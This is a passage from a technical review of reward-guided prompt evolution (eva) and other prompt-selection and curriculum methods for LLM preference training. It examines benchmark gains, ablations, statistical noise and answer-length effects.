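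This contrast fits the minimax-regret motivation. UltraFeedback already covers everyday instructions like those in AlpacaEval, and eva leads on the harder Arena-Hard prompts. The evolved prompts are also harder. Another language model rated the complexity of the original prompts at 2.90 out of 5 and that of the first round of evolved prompts at 3.84. But Arena-Hard's plain win rates don't correct for answer length, so longer answers might also explain the lead.

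On MT-Bench, eva leads more consistently, with average scores of 8.90, 8.78, 8.92 and 8.89, compared with 8.64, 8.64, 8.76 and 8.74 for human prompts. With DPO, most of the lead comes from the second turn of each conversation, where eva scores 8.75 and human prompts 8.39. Ye and colleagues suggest that evolved prompts resemble follow-up questions. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so leads of 0.14 to 0.26 points are hard to interpret, although eva leads in all four cases.

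The two arms use the same number of prompts and updates but different amounts of compute. The human-prompt arm samples six answers to each of 10,000 prompts, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. If the creator also scores each old prompt with six fresh answers, eva needs 120,000 rollouts, plus the compute to write 10,000 new prompts. Sampling 12 answers per prompt in the human-prompt arm would have used about as many rollouts as eva and widened the gap between the best and worst answers, which might have made better training pairs.

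For a developer who has no more human prompts, the relevant comparison is between eva and further training on the original 10,000. Ye and colleagues ran this comparison and conclude that longer training on a fixed set can't match eva. They show the result only as a curve, without giving the numbers, so it is less informative than the comparison with fresh human prompts.

### Online training with the same number of prompts

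The online experiments allow a cleaner comparison. Each arm trains in one continuous run, and the developers report results after 10,000 prompts, counting repeats and rewrites. They call this amount 1x, so 3x means 30,000 prompts. The optimiser in the table is RLOO, a group-based method like GRPO.

| Training | Prompts consumed | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, human prompts | 10,000 | 52.6 | 54.23 | 8.68 |
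| RLOO with eva | 10,000 | 57.3 | 55.02 | 8.87 |
| RLOO with eva | 20,000 | 60.5 | 57.10 | 8.96 |
| RLOO with eva | 30,000 | 62.4 | 61.04 | 9.09 |
| RLOO, human prompts | 60,000 | 62.7 | 62.91 | 9.07 |

At 10,000 prompts, eva leads by 4.7 points on Arena-Hard. In a parallel experiment with online DPO, eva scored 55.0% and human prompts scored 52.1%, a lead of 2.9 points. Neither lead reaches the 5-point standard, but both are larger than the 0.3 points from offline DPO. The leads on AlpacaEval are again small, at 0.8 and 0.3 points.

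Eva also needed fewer human prompts to reach this result. Its first 10,000 prompts consist of about 5,800 originals and 4,200 rewrites if the warm-up lasts 200 updates, or about 6,600 and 3,400 if it lasts 400. So replacing more than a third of the human prompts with rewrites seems at least harmless and may have helped considerably. As in the offline comparison, though, eva used more computation than the plain run.

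The online gain in the abstract, from 52.6% to 62.4%, compares training on 10,000 prompts with training on 30,000. At equal size, the gain is 4.7 points. The other 5.1 points came with training eva for three times as long. A fair comparison for the 62.4% would be RLOO trained on 30,000 human prompts, but the published table doesn't include that result.

The table has no result for human prompts at 3x, so eva's lead at that size depends on how the missing value is estimated. Human prompts took RLOO from a 52.6% win rate at 1x to 62.7% at 6x. If the win rate rose in a straight line with the number of prompts, it would be 56.6% at 3x, and eva would lead by 5.8 points. If each doubling of the prompts raised the win rate by the same amount, it would be 58.8%, and eva would lead by 3.6 points. If the win rate had already levelled off by 3x, eva would have no lead.

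The comparison also lacks a run that trains RLOO on the same 10,000 human prompts three times. By the end of the 3x run, eva has trained on each original prompt once and on about 20,000 rewrites, so three passes over the originals would match the total amount of training. Without that run, the later gains could come from longer training as much as from the rewrites.

According to the lay summary of *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, eva outperforms models trained with more human data. The offline results support this to some extent, because the human-prompt arm had seen 20,000 human prompts and eva 10,000. The online results don't, because RLOO with 60,000 human prompts is 0.3 points ahead of eva on Arena-Hard and 1.9 points ahead on AlpacaEval, while eva leads only on MT-Bench, by 0.02. Eva came that close with half the training prompts and a sixth of the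 human-written ones, which would be valuable to anyone who pays people to write prompts.

### Longer runs and an unstable baseline

Ye and colleagues also continued the offline DPO experiments for more rounds, with 10,000, 20,000 or 60,000 prompts per round. They number eva's rounds from one to three, not counting the ordinary first round that comes before them. In the smaller set-ups, eva's last result therefore comes after four rounds of training, and the human-prompt arm's last result comes after three. The table gives Arena-Hard win rates by total number of rounds.

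| Prompts per round | Source after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Fresh human prompts | 51.6 | 59.8 | 61.2 | not run |
| 10,000 | eva | 51.6 | 60.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| 20,000 | Fresh human prompts | 53.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 | not run |
| 20,000 | eva | 53.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
| 60,000 | eva | 58.9 | 59.6 | 61.9 | not run |

With 10,000 prompts per round, eva leads human prompts by 0.8 points after three rounds, 62.0% to 61.2%. This is also the closest available comparison to the online experiment's missing 3x arm, since both arms have used 30,000 prompts by then. It suggests that human prompts can come close to eva's result when the training settings suit them, although results from offline DPO may not carry over to RLOO.

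With 20,000 prompts per round, both arms start the second round from the same model at 53.2%. Eva gains 6.3 points and the human-prompt arm loses 6.2. The gap is 13.2 points after three rounds, or 14.6 between the arms' final results.

A gap that large reflects the stability of the training more than the quality of the prompts. Fresh human prompts from the same collection added 8.2 points in the second round of the smaller experiment. Training on all of UltraFeedback in three rounds of 20,000 prompts ended at 46.8%, while training on all 60,000 prompts in one round gave 58.9%. Splitting the collection into rounds alone lowered the score by 12.1 points, which is more than eva's lead over any stable baseline.

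Neither the number of updates nor restarting from a trained model can explain the collapse by itself. With the default two passes, a round of 20,000 prompts takes 5,000 updates and a round of 60,000 takes 15,000, yet the longer round went well. Restarting caused no trouble with 10,000 prompts per round. Ye and colleagues suspect a loss of plasticity, meaning that a network gets worse at learning from new data as training goes on. But the model at 53.2% could still learn from evolved prompts, so it had not lost plasticity in general. Perhaps, as they suggest, evolved prompts restore plasticity by acting as a kind of regulariser.

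This may also have been an unlucky run. The paper gives a single random seed, 42, and no error bars. The third round doesn't count as a repetition, because it started from the model that the second had already damaged. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the time for an extensive search over training settings in these experiments. A developer who saw the win rate fall from 53.2% to 47.0% would go back to the earlier checkpoint and change something.

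Even so, the collapse may count in eva's favour. Eva improved in every round at all three sizes, and the developers didn't tune it extensively either. If several seeds showed the same pattern, greater robustness would be a real advantage, perhaps more useful than a point or two on Arena-Hard. But robustness depends on how often training fails, and one failure isn't enough to estimate that.

The run with 60,000 prompts per round tests whether evolving prompts can also keep a model improving once the original pool runs out. Eva added 0.7 points in its first round and another 2.3 in the next. No human prompts remained for a comparison. A second and third pass over the same 60,000 could have served as a control, but the published results don't include one.

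Starting with more human prompts seems to have made little difference to eva's final score. Eva reached 61.9% starting from 60,000 human prompts and 62.0% starting from 10,000, after the same number of rounds. Nearly all the long, stable runs, offline or online, finished between 61% and 63%, including those that used only human prompts. The model, the reward model or the judge may impose a ceiling in that range. If so, eva's main benefit in these experiments would be reaching the ceiling with fewer human prompts.

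### Other tests, and what a repeat would need

The gains on chat benchmarks didn't carry over to other abilities. Ye and colleagues tested the DPO and SPPO models on six further benchmarks, which included mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness. One round of eva changed no score by more than about 0.6 points. The DPO model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, went from 24.56% to 24.26%, even though the creator had shifted the training prompts towards mathematics and coding. A reward model fitted to preferences may reward clearer explanations without making the final answers more accurate.

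All these results come from one 9-billion-parameter model and one prompt collection. Gemma-2-9B-it began with a win rate of 41.3%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and a newer model might already answer most of the evolved prompts well. The experiments ran on machines with eight H100 GPUs, and the paper gives the software versions and most training settings. Another group could therefore repeat the 20,000-prompt comparison with several seeds and add RLOO runs on 30,000 human prompts and on three passes over the original 10,000.

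## How much of the gain comes from new prompts rather than adaptation?

In eva's main offline experiment, about 70% of the Arena-Hard gain appeared without any adaptive choice of prompts. Ye and colleagues used DPO to train several second-round models from the same checkpoint, which scored 51.6%, and changed one part of the method at a time. Rewriting randomly chosen prompts raised the win rate to 57.5%, while rewriting prompts chosen by reward gap raised it to 60.1%. Adaptation therefore accounts for 2.6 of the 8.5 points, and with one run per arm, a difference of that size could be chance.

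### Splitting the gain

| What the second round trained on | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 51.6 | 55.01 | 8.66 |
| Old prompts, picked by reward gap | 55.3 | 54.22 | 8.69 |
| Rewrites of prompts picked at random | 57.5 | 53.43 | 8.71 |
| Rewrites of prompts picked by reward gap | 60.1 | 55.35 | 8.90 |
| Fresh human prompts | 59.8 | 55.74 | 8.64 |

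The two arms with rewrites give the cleanest comparison because, as described, they differ only in how the creator picks the prompts it rewrites. Their compute isn't quite equal, because random picking doesn't need scored answers to the old prompts. The random arm could have used that compute for more rollouts.

The other 5.9 points can't all be credited to the rewriting, because a second round of training on almost any prompts might have helped. The natural comparison is a second round on the same 10,000 prompts, but Ye and colleagues show that result only as a curve. Without the number, readers can't calculate how much rewriting adds to a plain second round.

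Fresh human prompts scored 2.3 points higher than random rewrites. At face value, random rewrites are slightly worse training prompts than new human ones, and selecting rewrites by reward gap makes up the difference. A developer with plenty of unused human prompts would then gain little from rewriting prompts or selecting among the rewrites.

On AlpacaEval, by contrast, random rewrites lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.6 points, and selecting prompts by reward gap raised it by 1.9, for a net gain of 0.3 points. On everyday instructions, then, adaptation mostly offset the loss from rewriting.

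### Could 2.6 points be noise?

The rough figures in the second section put the standard error of a difference on Arena-Hard at 2.2 points with paired scoring, or 2.6 with some allowance for training seeds. Using the larger figure, the lead of 2.6 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval runs from −2.5 to +7.7. On AlpacaEval, the lead is 1.1 standard errors if the same rule for paired scores holds. Combining the two benchmarks gives about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. That calculation ignores seed noise, which the benchmarks share because they test the same two models.

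A longer benchmark wouldn't make a 2.6-point lead significant. The standard error would have to be 1.3 points or less, and seed noise of 1 point per arm already contributes 1.4.

The experiments do include a partial repeat of the adaptive arm. Ye and colleagues tried three versions of the gap: the best score minus the worst, minus the average, and minus the second best. The runs scored 60.1%, 60.0% and 60.0%. A fourth run took the prompts with the largest gaps instead of sampling, and it scored 59.5%. Since four separate runs scored about the same, it is unlikely that the 60.1% was due to luck. But all four are compared with a single run on random rewrites, and if that run scored low by chance, all four leads are too large. Of the useful experiments here, repeating the random arm a few times would take the least compute.

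### The arm without rewriting was probably smaller

Selecting existing prompts by reward gap, without rewriting them, gave 55.3%. Ye and colleagues credit the remaining 4.8 points to rewriting and conclude that adaptive training on a fixed pool is not enough. However, they describe the selection-only condition as training on "only the informative subset", and their appendix sets that subset at 25% of the pool.

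If the arm had 2,500 prompts where the others had 10,000, two passes at eight prompts per batch gave it 625 updates, compared with 2,500 for the others. The trainer may instead have repeated the 2,500 prompts to reach the same number of updates, in which case the model saw each prompt eight times and could have overfitted. The paper doesn't make clear which happened. In both cases, the 4.8 points combine the effect of rewriting with the effect of having four times as many distinct prompts.

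If the selection run used only 2,500 old prompts, selection looks rather effective, because a quarter of the training would have produced a gain of 3.7 points, or 44% of eva's whole gain. But the same appendix doesn't describe a run on 2,500 randomly picked old prompts, so any short second round might have produced the same gain. A run on 2,500 of the rewrites would also have allowed a comparison of selected and rewritten prompts with equal amounts of training.

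### Which prompts should the creator rewrite?

The choice of signal affected results more than whether a signal was used. In each of these arms, the creator sampled prompts with probability proportional to the quantity in the first column, then rewrote them.

| Weight given to a prompt | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-controlled) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst (eva's default) | 60.1 | 55.35 |
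| Best score minus average | 60.0 | 56.01 |
| Best score minus second best | 60.0 | 55.96 |
| Average score | 58.5 | 55.01 |
| Equal for all prompts | 57.5 | 53.43 |
| Inverse of the average score | 56.7 | 55.04 |
| Reward variance | 54.8 | 54.58 |
| Inverse of the reward gap | 52.3 | 53.84 |

The clearest result comes from inverting the gap, which favors near-tied prompts. This finished 7.8 points below the default, a difference of three standard errors even with seed noise included, and 5.2 points below random selection. The evidence that near-tied prompts hurt is therefore stronger than the evidence that large-gap prompts help. This fits the earlier point that DPO learns an almost arbitrary preference from a near-tie. Ye and colleagues suggest that such prompts may be unlearnable or irrelevant.

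The inverted gap also skews the weights much more sharply than the default does. It gives a prompt with a gap of 0.01 seventy times the weight of one with a gap of 0.7, while the default gives a gap of 0.7 only twice the weight of 0.35. The inverted arm therefore trained almost entirely on descendants of the least useful prompts, while the default arm mildly favoured the more useful ones. A simpler rule that drops the near-ties and picks evenly from the rest might do as well as eva's weights, but the experiment didn't include one.

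Picking prompts with a high average score gave 58.5%, only 1.6 points behind the default and well within the noise. The model already answers these prompts well, so this result fits poorly with the idea that a curriculum works by finding what the model can't yet do. Favouring prompts with a low average score gave 56.7%, so neither approach differs clearly from picking at random.

On AlpacaEval, random picking scored lower than favouring high averages, favouring low averages or using the inverted gap. It is hard to see why a rule and its opposite would both help, so the simplest explanation is that the random arm's one run came out low on this benchmark. That is a reason to discount the default's 1.9-point lead over random picking there, and perhaps some of its 2.6-point lead on Arena-Hard.

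### Is the reward gap a good stand-in for regret?

Eva's reward gap derives from reinforcement-learning research in which a program designs mazes or navigation tasks, called levels, to train an agent. Like Eva, these methods aim for high regret but have to estimate it. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers called this estimate the Achilles' heel of the approach.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) checked two of the usual estimates. The first is the highest return the agent has ever had on a level minus the return the agent predicts. The second is the average amount by which results exceeded the agent's predictions. The paper compared each estimate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1.

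The first estimate did not correlate with learnability and correlated only slightly with the success rate. The second correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that many levels the agent had mastered still got high scores. A curriculum based on either would spend much of its time on levels the agent could already solve. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the estimates were poor because the agent observed only a small part of its surroundings and predicted its prospects badly.

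True regret worked well when it could be computed. On levels known to be solvable, using 1 − p as the score produced an agent that matched the one trained by the paper's own method, which picks levels with the highest p(1 − p). When unsolvable levels were included, the same score did badly because it ranked them first.

How far does this count against eva? Less than the title suggests, since eva compares the actual rewards of sampled answers and needs no prediction from the model. Suppose a checker marks answers right or wrong. Eva's online gap, the best score minus the average, is then the share of wrong answers, or zero if no answer is right. With G answers per prompt, its expected value is

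(1 − p) − (1 − p)ᴳ.

The first term is the oracle score that worked well for Rutherford and colleagues, and the second removes prompts on which every sample failed. With six answers, the expression peaks at a pass rate of about 0.3, so it gives higher scores to somewhat harder prompts than p(1 − p) does, and clearly not to prompts the model has mastered. The pattern is less clear with graded rewards, but Ye and colleagues found that the topic with the lowest average reward in UltraFeedback had the largest reward gap, which is the reverse of the bias in the navigation task.

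Rutherford and colleagues worked only with tasks that an agent either completes or fails. For other tasks, they propose selecting levels by the variance of rewards over repeated attempts at the same level. But when Eva's developers selected prompts this way, they got 54.8%, which was lower than with random selection.

That result is odd, because the variance and the gap of the same six scores can't differ much in what they favour. For a gap of g, the variance is smallest when the four middle scores sit halfway between the extremes, and largest when three scores sit at each end:

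g²/12 ≤ variance ≤ g²/4.

With six answers per prompt, two prompts with equal reward variance can have reward gaps, measured from highest to lowest reward, that differ by a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. A prompt whose gap exceeds another's by more than that factor must therefore also have the higher variance. Yet Ye and colleagues report only a weak correlation between gap and variance, and argue that prompts with equal variance can have very different gaps.

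Weighting by variance favours large gaps more steeply, roughly by their square, but that alone can't explain the poor result. Taking only the largest gaps is steeper still and gave 59.5%. Maybe the developers computed the two signals from different sets of answers, or the variance arm had a bad training run. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 54.8% is weak evidence against variance as a signal.

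*No Regrets* also shows that a curriculum's measured benefit can depend on the test. In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar average success over random levels. The better curricula did better only when Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on the levels where it performed worst. They used ten seeds for that task and gave their own method fewer updates to compensate for its extra rollouts. Eva also targets worst-case regret, so an average win rate may miss part of its benefit. Testing each model on its weakest prompts would show whether it does, with new answers sampled after the prompts are chosen, because some prompts will look weak only by chance.

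### Who wrote the prompts, and how

Only a small part of offline eva is adaptive. The reward gap determines which old prompts the creator rewrites, but nothing after that depends on the solver. The instructions to the prompt writer are fixed in advance and contain no rewards or sample answers. Ye and colleagues call this the method's main weakness, and they also note that rewriting one prompt at a time limits diversity.

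The offline version also doesn't check the rewrites' reward gaps before drawing 8,000 of them evenly. One earlier method for designing levels scores each edited level and keeps only those with high estimated regret. Filtering eva's rewrites in the same way would give adaptation a fairer chance. A trainer could write 20,000 new prompts, train one model on the 8,000 with the largest reward gaps, and train another on 8,000 picked at random.

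The style of rewriting made at least as much difference as the choice of what to rewrite. With selection by reward gap held constant, four sets of rewriting instructions gave these Arena-Hard results:

- 60.6% for EvolComplexity, which asks for harder prompts, for instance with more reasoning steps
- 60.1% for Evol-Instruct, the default
- 58.7% for EvolQuality, which asks for more helpful and relevant prompts
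- 57.2% for Self-Instruct, which writes independent variations of similar length

The spread is 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for adaptive selection. Self-Instruct with adaptive selection reached 57.2%, no better than Evol-Instruct without it (57.5%). Noise could account for much of this as well, but the order is what we would expect if training on harder prompts raises Arena-Hard scores.

It is also unclear which model wrote the prompts. The appendix of Ye and colleagues lists two defaults for the software that rewrites prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-2-9B-it, but does not specify which experiments used each. Gemma-2-9B-it is the solver's starting model. Gemini 1.5 Pro is far larger, and according to the paper's abstract, eva approaches its performance.

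If Gemma wrote the prompts, the model improved with no outside help except the reward model. If Gemini wrote them, some of the gain may come from knowledge that a stronger model put into the prompts. That could help explain why evolved prompts performed about as well as human ones, but it can't explain why they beat random rewrites, provided that the same model wrote the prompts in both arms.

### Longer answers

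The second round with eva lengthened the average answer on Arena-Hard from 651 to 733 (presumably tokens), and the benchmark's win rate has no length correction. Across the 20 models for which Ye and colleagues list both answer length and win rate, the two correlate at 0.92. Much of that correlation comes from the five models with the shortest answers. Among the other 15, whose answers average more than 700, it is only about 0.5.

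Eva raised the plain AlpacaEval win rate from 51.68% to 55.53%, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 0.34 points. Correcting for length removes about nine-tenths of the gain. Some of the added length may be useful detail, but a judge biased toward longer answers would produce the same pattern.

Answer length explains less of the difference between eva and human prompts. After a second round on fresh human prompts, answers also grew, to a length of 718, which was 2% shorter than eva's. After another round, the model trained on human prompts gave longer answers than the one trained with eva (802 versus 787) but scored 0.8 points lower.

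In the runs with 20,000 prompts per round, however, the human-prompt arm collapsed to 47.0% and its answers shrank to a length of 601, while eva's grew to 826, making them 37% longer. This gap could be a symptom of the collapse or part of the reason the judge scored the human-prompt arm so low.

The table of signals doesn't give answer lengths for adaptive selection. The best evidence on whether length explains its gain is its 1.9-point lead over random rewrites on length-controlled AlpacaEval, which longer answers shouldn't produce. Length is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the total gain, but a weaker one for the part due to adaptation.

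### Harder prompts and a different mix of topics

Most of the rise in prompt complexity came in eva's first round, and the next two rounds raised the average rating only from 3.84 to 3.98. Random rewrites come from the same instructions, so they should be about as complex as eva's prompts. Complexity is therefore a good candidate to explain the 5.9-point gain that needed no adaptation.

The shift towards mathematics and coding could explain the rest, since selection by reward gap favours topics on which the solver's answers vary. If Arena-Hard leans the same way, the adaptive arm trains on more of the kind of question that the benchmark contains. That would be a real benefit of adaptation, but it would be easy to copy. A developer could build a fixed set of random rewrites with eva's final topic proportions, without scoring individual prompts. If that set also reached 60%, the useful information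 from adaptation was the topic mix.

Ye and colleagues also cite as evidence for adaptation that eva improves with a better reward model. When a 27-billion-parameter reward model replaced the default, eva's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 55.35% to 56.12% and its Arena-Hard score from 60.1% to 60.3%, but its MT-Bench score fell from 8.90 to 8.75. A better reward model should identify useful prompts more reliably, but it is also used to choose the best and worst answers for the DPO pairs, which would help a fixed prompt set too. The comparison can't separate these two effects because it didn't test the larger reward model with unselected prompts.

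### How many rewrites, and in what order

A curriculum might also help by giving the model hard prompts only after it has learned from easier ones. Ye and colleagues tested this by training the original chat model on the old and evolved prompts together. This mixed set scored 59.8%, compared with 60.1% for two separate rounds, and was 0.8 points behind on AlpacaEval. The content of the prompts seems to have mattered more than their order.

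If the combined set holds about 20,000 prompts, the closest human-prompt comparison for this run is one round on 20,000 prompts, which scored 53.2%. The run's 6.6-point lead would be significant by the rough standard used so far. However, the human-prompt result comes from the series that later collapsed, so it may reflect unsuitable training settings more than the prompts.

In the online experiments, Ye and colleagues normally took half of each batch from the buffer of rewrites after the warm-up, but they also tried a quarter and three-quarters.

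| Share of each batch from the buffer | Arena-Hard after 10,000 prompts | After 20,000 | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain RLOO on human prompts) | 52.6 | not reported | not reported |
| 25% | 57.5 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| 50% | 57.3 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| 75% | 57.0 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

In the first column, the gain does not keep growing as rewrites are added. With a 25% share, rewrites make up about 2,000 of the first 10,000 prompts, counting the warm-up, and the win rate is 4.9 points higher than with none. Raising the number of rewrites to between 5,000 and 6,300 lowers the win rate by half a point. If rewrites were much better training material than human prompts, adding more should help more. Perhaps a small number is enough to supply whatever the human prompts lack. The plain RLOO run may also have scored unusually low, which would inflate eva's online lead at every share.

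Writing eight new versions of each chosen prompt, rather than four, added 0.3 to 0.7 points. Ye and colleagues attribute this to better coverage and diversity, though differences this small could easily be noise. None of the online runs rewrote prompts at random, so we can't tell how much of the 4.7-point lead over human prompts in the standard online set-up came from new prompts and how much from adaptation.

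## Does selecting prompts from a fixed pool improve preference training?

Selecting prompts from a fixed pool has helped in several experiments. The best-supported method scores every prompt once before training and drops those the model answers worst, so it isn't adaptive. It raised length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates by about 2 points over using the whole pool. The evidence for selection that changes during training is mixed. One method sped up learning compared with a plain run, but a broader test of another method found no consistent advantage over picking at random.

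### Training on hard and easy prompts

Xiao and colleagues applied their difficulty ranking from the first section to the roughly 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback. They used DPO to train one model on the hardest quarter (the prompts with the lowest mean reward) and three comparison models, each on the same number of prompts drawn at random from the rest. The model wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as the training pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

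| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

For Tulu, the 5.3-point gap is too large to be explained by which easier prompts happened to be drawn, since results from the three draws fell between 28.15 and 30.83. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, there is almost no gap.

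Xiao and colleagues conclude that more capable models handle hard prompts better. Size can't explain the difference between Tulu and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because both are versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model and differ only in their later training. Mistral started slightly below Tulu, but its gap was only half as large. With only three models, the differences could plausibly come from capability or from something else about each model's earlier training.

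### Dropping the hardest prompts

To see whether hard prompts should be left out, Xiao and colleagues compared the full pool with two smaller ones, one without the hardest prompts and one with the same number of prompts removed at random. They repeated the Tulu experiment with two other reward models.

| Model and reward model | Share dropped | Full pool | Random prompts dropped | Hardest prompts dropped |
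|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Skywork-Reward | 30% | 34.37 | 33.53 | 36.87 |
| Tulu, ArmoRM | 30% | 36.39 | 37.29 | 39.01 |
| Tulu, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 30% | 37.59 | 36.60 | 39.89 |
| Mistral, Skywork-Reward | 50% | 29.24 | 29.31 | 30.99 |

Dropping the hardest prompts beats random dropping by 1.7 to 3.3 points and the full pool by 1.8 to 2.6. Because it beats random dropping, the smaller pool doesn't explain the gain. No single row is conclusive, since each win rate has a binomial standard error of about 1.7 points before counting seed noise. The agreement across all four rows is stronger evidence, although three share a starting model and all four use the same test questions.

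Choosing what share of prompts to drop is a problem because the share can be tuned on the test itself. Xiao and colleagues tried shares from 10% to 50% for Tulu, found the best AlpacaEval result at about 30%, and suggest using a benchmark such as AlpacaEval 2 to choose the share. The three draws of easier prompts for Tulu had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. If five shares were equally good and their results varied by that much, the best result would beat the average of the five by about 1.5 points by chance.

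The runs with the other reward models used the same 30% share and beat the full pool by about as much as the original run did, so a lucky choice of share can't explain the whole gain. On Arena-Hard, however, dropping the hardest prompts beat the full pool by only 0.6 points for Tulu (39.8% against 39.2%) and 0.5 for Mistral. It beat random dropping by more, 3.6 and 1.3 points respectively. A cautious reading is that these models could do without their hardest prompts at no loss, and perhaps with a small gain.

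Training on a smaller pool of selected prompts may not save compute overall, because ranking the prompts also takes compute. Ranking 61,000 prompts with ten answers each requires about 610,000 answers, while making training pairs for the full pool with five answers each requires about 305,000. A trainer could reuse some of the ranking answers as training pairs, but would still generate more text than someone who skipped the ranking.

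This method takes the model into account but doesn't adapt as the model improves. Tulu's scores come from Tulu before training, so a prompt that is too hard at the start stays excluded. An adaptive version would score the dropped prompts again later and readmit those the model had become able to handle. Xiao and colleagues recommend work on such methods but didn't test one.

### Why hard prompts may teach less

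Xiao and colleagues tested whether hard prompts cause trouble because even the best of five answers is poor. For the hardest prompts, they drew 20 answers instead of five and used the best as the preferred answer. The win rate was 33.64% when they did this for the hardest 20% of prompts and 33.17% for the hardest 40%, compared with 34.37% for ordinary training. Taking the preferred answers from a 70-billion-parameter model gave 34.41% and 26.08%, respectively. They conclude that the model's own capacity is the limit.

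The reward model is another possible cause. If it can't tell good answers from bad ones on hard prompts, picking the highest-scoring of 20 answers will mostly select the one whose score is most inflated by error. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is evidence against this, because that model learned about as much from its hard prompts as from easier ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, since a stronger model may write answers that are easier to judge.

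*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested whether hard examples are mislabeled. It ranks preference pairs by validation loss, which is high when a trained model assigns a low probability to the recorded preference. Reversing the preferences in the hardest 40% of pairs brought only marginal gains, which the paper takes as evidence that hard examples aren't necessarily errors.

This test can rule out labels that are mostly wrong, but not labels that are close to random. If 80% of the hard labels were wrong, reversing them would leave only 20% wrong and should help a lot. If half were wrong, reversing them would have little overall effect, and it would be better to drop the pairs. The paper's method, Selective DPO, keeps the 50% of the data that suits the model's capacity and beats all its baselines on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The paper also finds that larger models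 benefit more from difficult examples, which fits the pattern in Xiao and colleagues' results.

Dropping prompts with low mean rewards might discard the ones that eva's rule would rewrite first, since the lowest-scoring topic in UltraFeedback also had the largest reward gap.

### Easy to hard

Xiao and colleagues tried an easy-to-hard schedule, which gave Tulu a win rate of 33.78%, compared with 34.37% for random order. The 0.6-point difference is well within the noise, so the result shows no benefit, though it can't exclude a small one.

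Li and Zhang (2025), in *2D-Curri-DPO*, report a large benefit from a more elaborate training order. They score each prompt's complexity by having a reference model write ten answers and measuring how much the answers vary in perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). They score the clarity of each pair of answers by the difference between the two quality ratings. They split both scores into thirds to form a three-by-three grid, then train on its cells in order, from simple prompts with clear preferences to complex prompts with subtle ones.

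The main experiment used about 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that had not yet received preference training. The arms trained for roughly the same number of steps, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| Training | MT-Bench | Win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the clearest pair for each prompt | 7.08 | 82.9 |
| DPO on three pairs per prompt, shuffled | 6.91 | 79.3 |
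| Ordered by prompt complexity only | 7.25 | 85.2 |
| Ordered by clarity only | 7.45 | 88.1 |
| Ordered by both | 7.71 | 89.5 |

The lead over shuffled pairs is 0.80 points on MT-Bench, but the ordered arms also update DPO's reference model. They replace the frozen copy of the starting model with the current model whenever the two have drifted far enough apart, which lets the model move further from where it began. When Li and Zhang kept the copy fixed in their full method, the score fell to 7.40, leaving 0.49 points for the order and the gradual transitions between cells. The comparison lacks a run that shuffled the pairs but still updated the copy, which would show the effect of ordering more clearly.

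The clarity of the pairs also seems to matter more than the complexity of the prompts. In the table, ordering by clarity alone gained more than ordering by complexity alone, and adding less clear pairs in random order did worse than leaving them out. The curriculum may mainly limit the harm from near-ties, in which case dropping them might work as well as postponing them.

Some details reduce confidence in the paper. It calls its breakdown of reasoning scores "hypothesized" and describes two ways of measuring prompt complexity. Some printed differences don't match the scores beside them. For instance, a lead of 0.21 on MT-Bench appears as 2.1. The main results may still be right, but they need independent replication before they can outweigh a null result. In any case, the order comes from scores fixed before training, and only the reference copy changes with the model's progress.

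### Updating priorities during training

Liu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *MRACL*, tested a curriculum that responds to results as they come in. A 235-billion-parameter judge rates each answer from 0 to 10 on truthfulness, helpfulness, uncertainty and instruction following. Each prompt gets an average score on each criterion, and the average over all prompts serves as an estimate of the model's current ability.

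Early in training, the method favours prompts whose scores lie close to that average. Later, it increasingly favours prompts with low scores that are balanced across the four qualities. Suppose the average is 6 on every quality, the landlord prompt scores 7, 6, 5 and 6, and a harder prompt scores 2 on everything. The formula gives each prompt a value, and the prompt with the lower value comes first. At the start, the value is the distance from the average, which is 1.4 for the landlord prompt and 8 for the harder one, so the landlord prompt comes first. By the end, the values are 8.1 and 2.7, so the harder prompt comes first. If their scores stayed the same, they would swap places shortly after the halfway point. Two further terms favour prompts whose rewards have recently risen and prompts that the trainer has seldom used.

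The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each run took 120 steps, with 256 prompts per step and two rollouts per prompt. After 100 steps, the curriculum's average win rate against the untrained model was 63.1%, compared with 57.4% for plain training and 60.0% for DUMP, a curriculum that selects by expected advantage. A model other than the training judge decided these comparisons, which reduces the risk that the gains reflect only the training judge's preferences. Planned easy-to-hard training scored 56.9%, no better than plain training, which is consistent with Xiao and colleagues' results.

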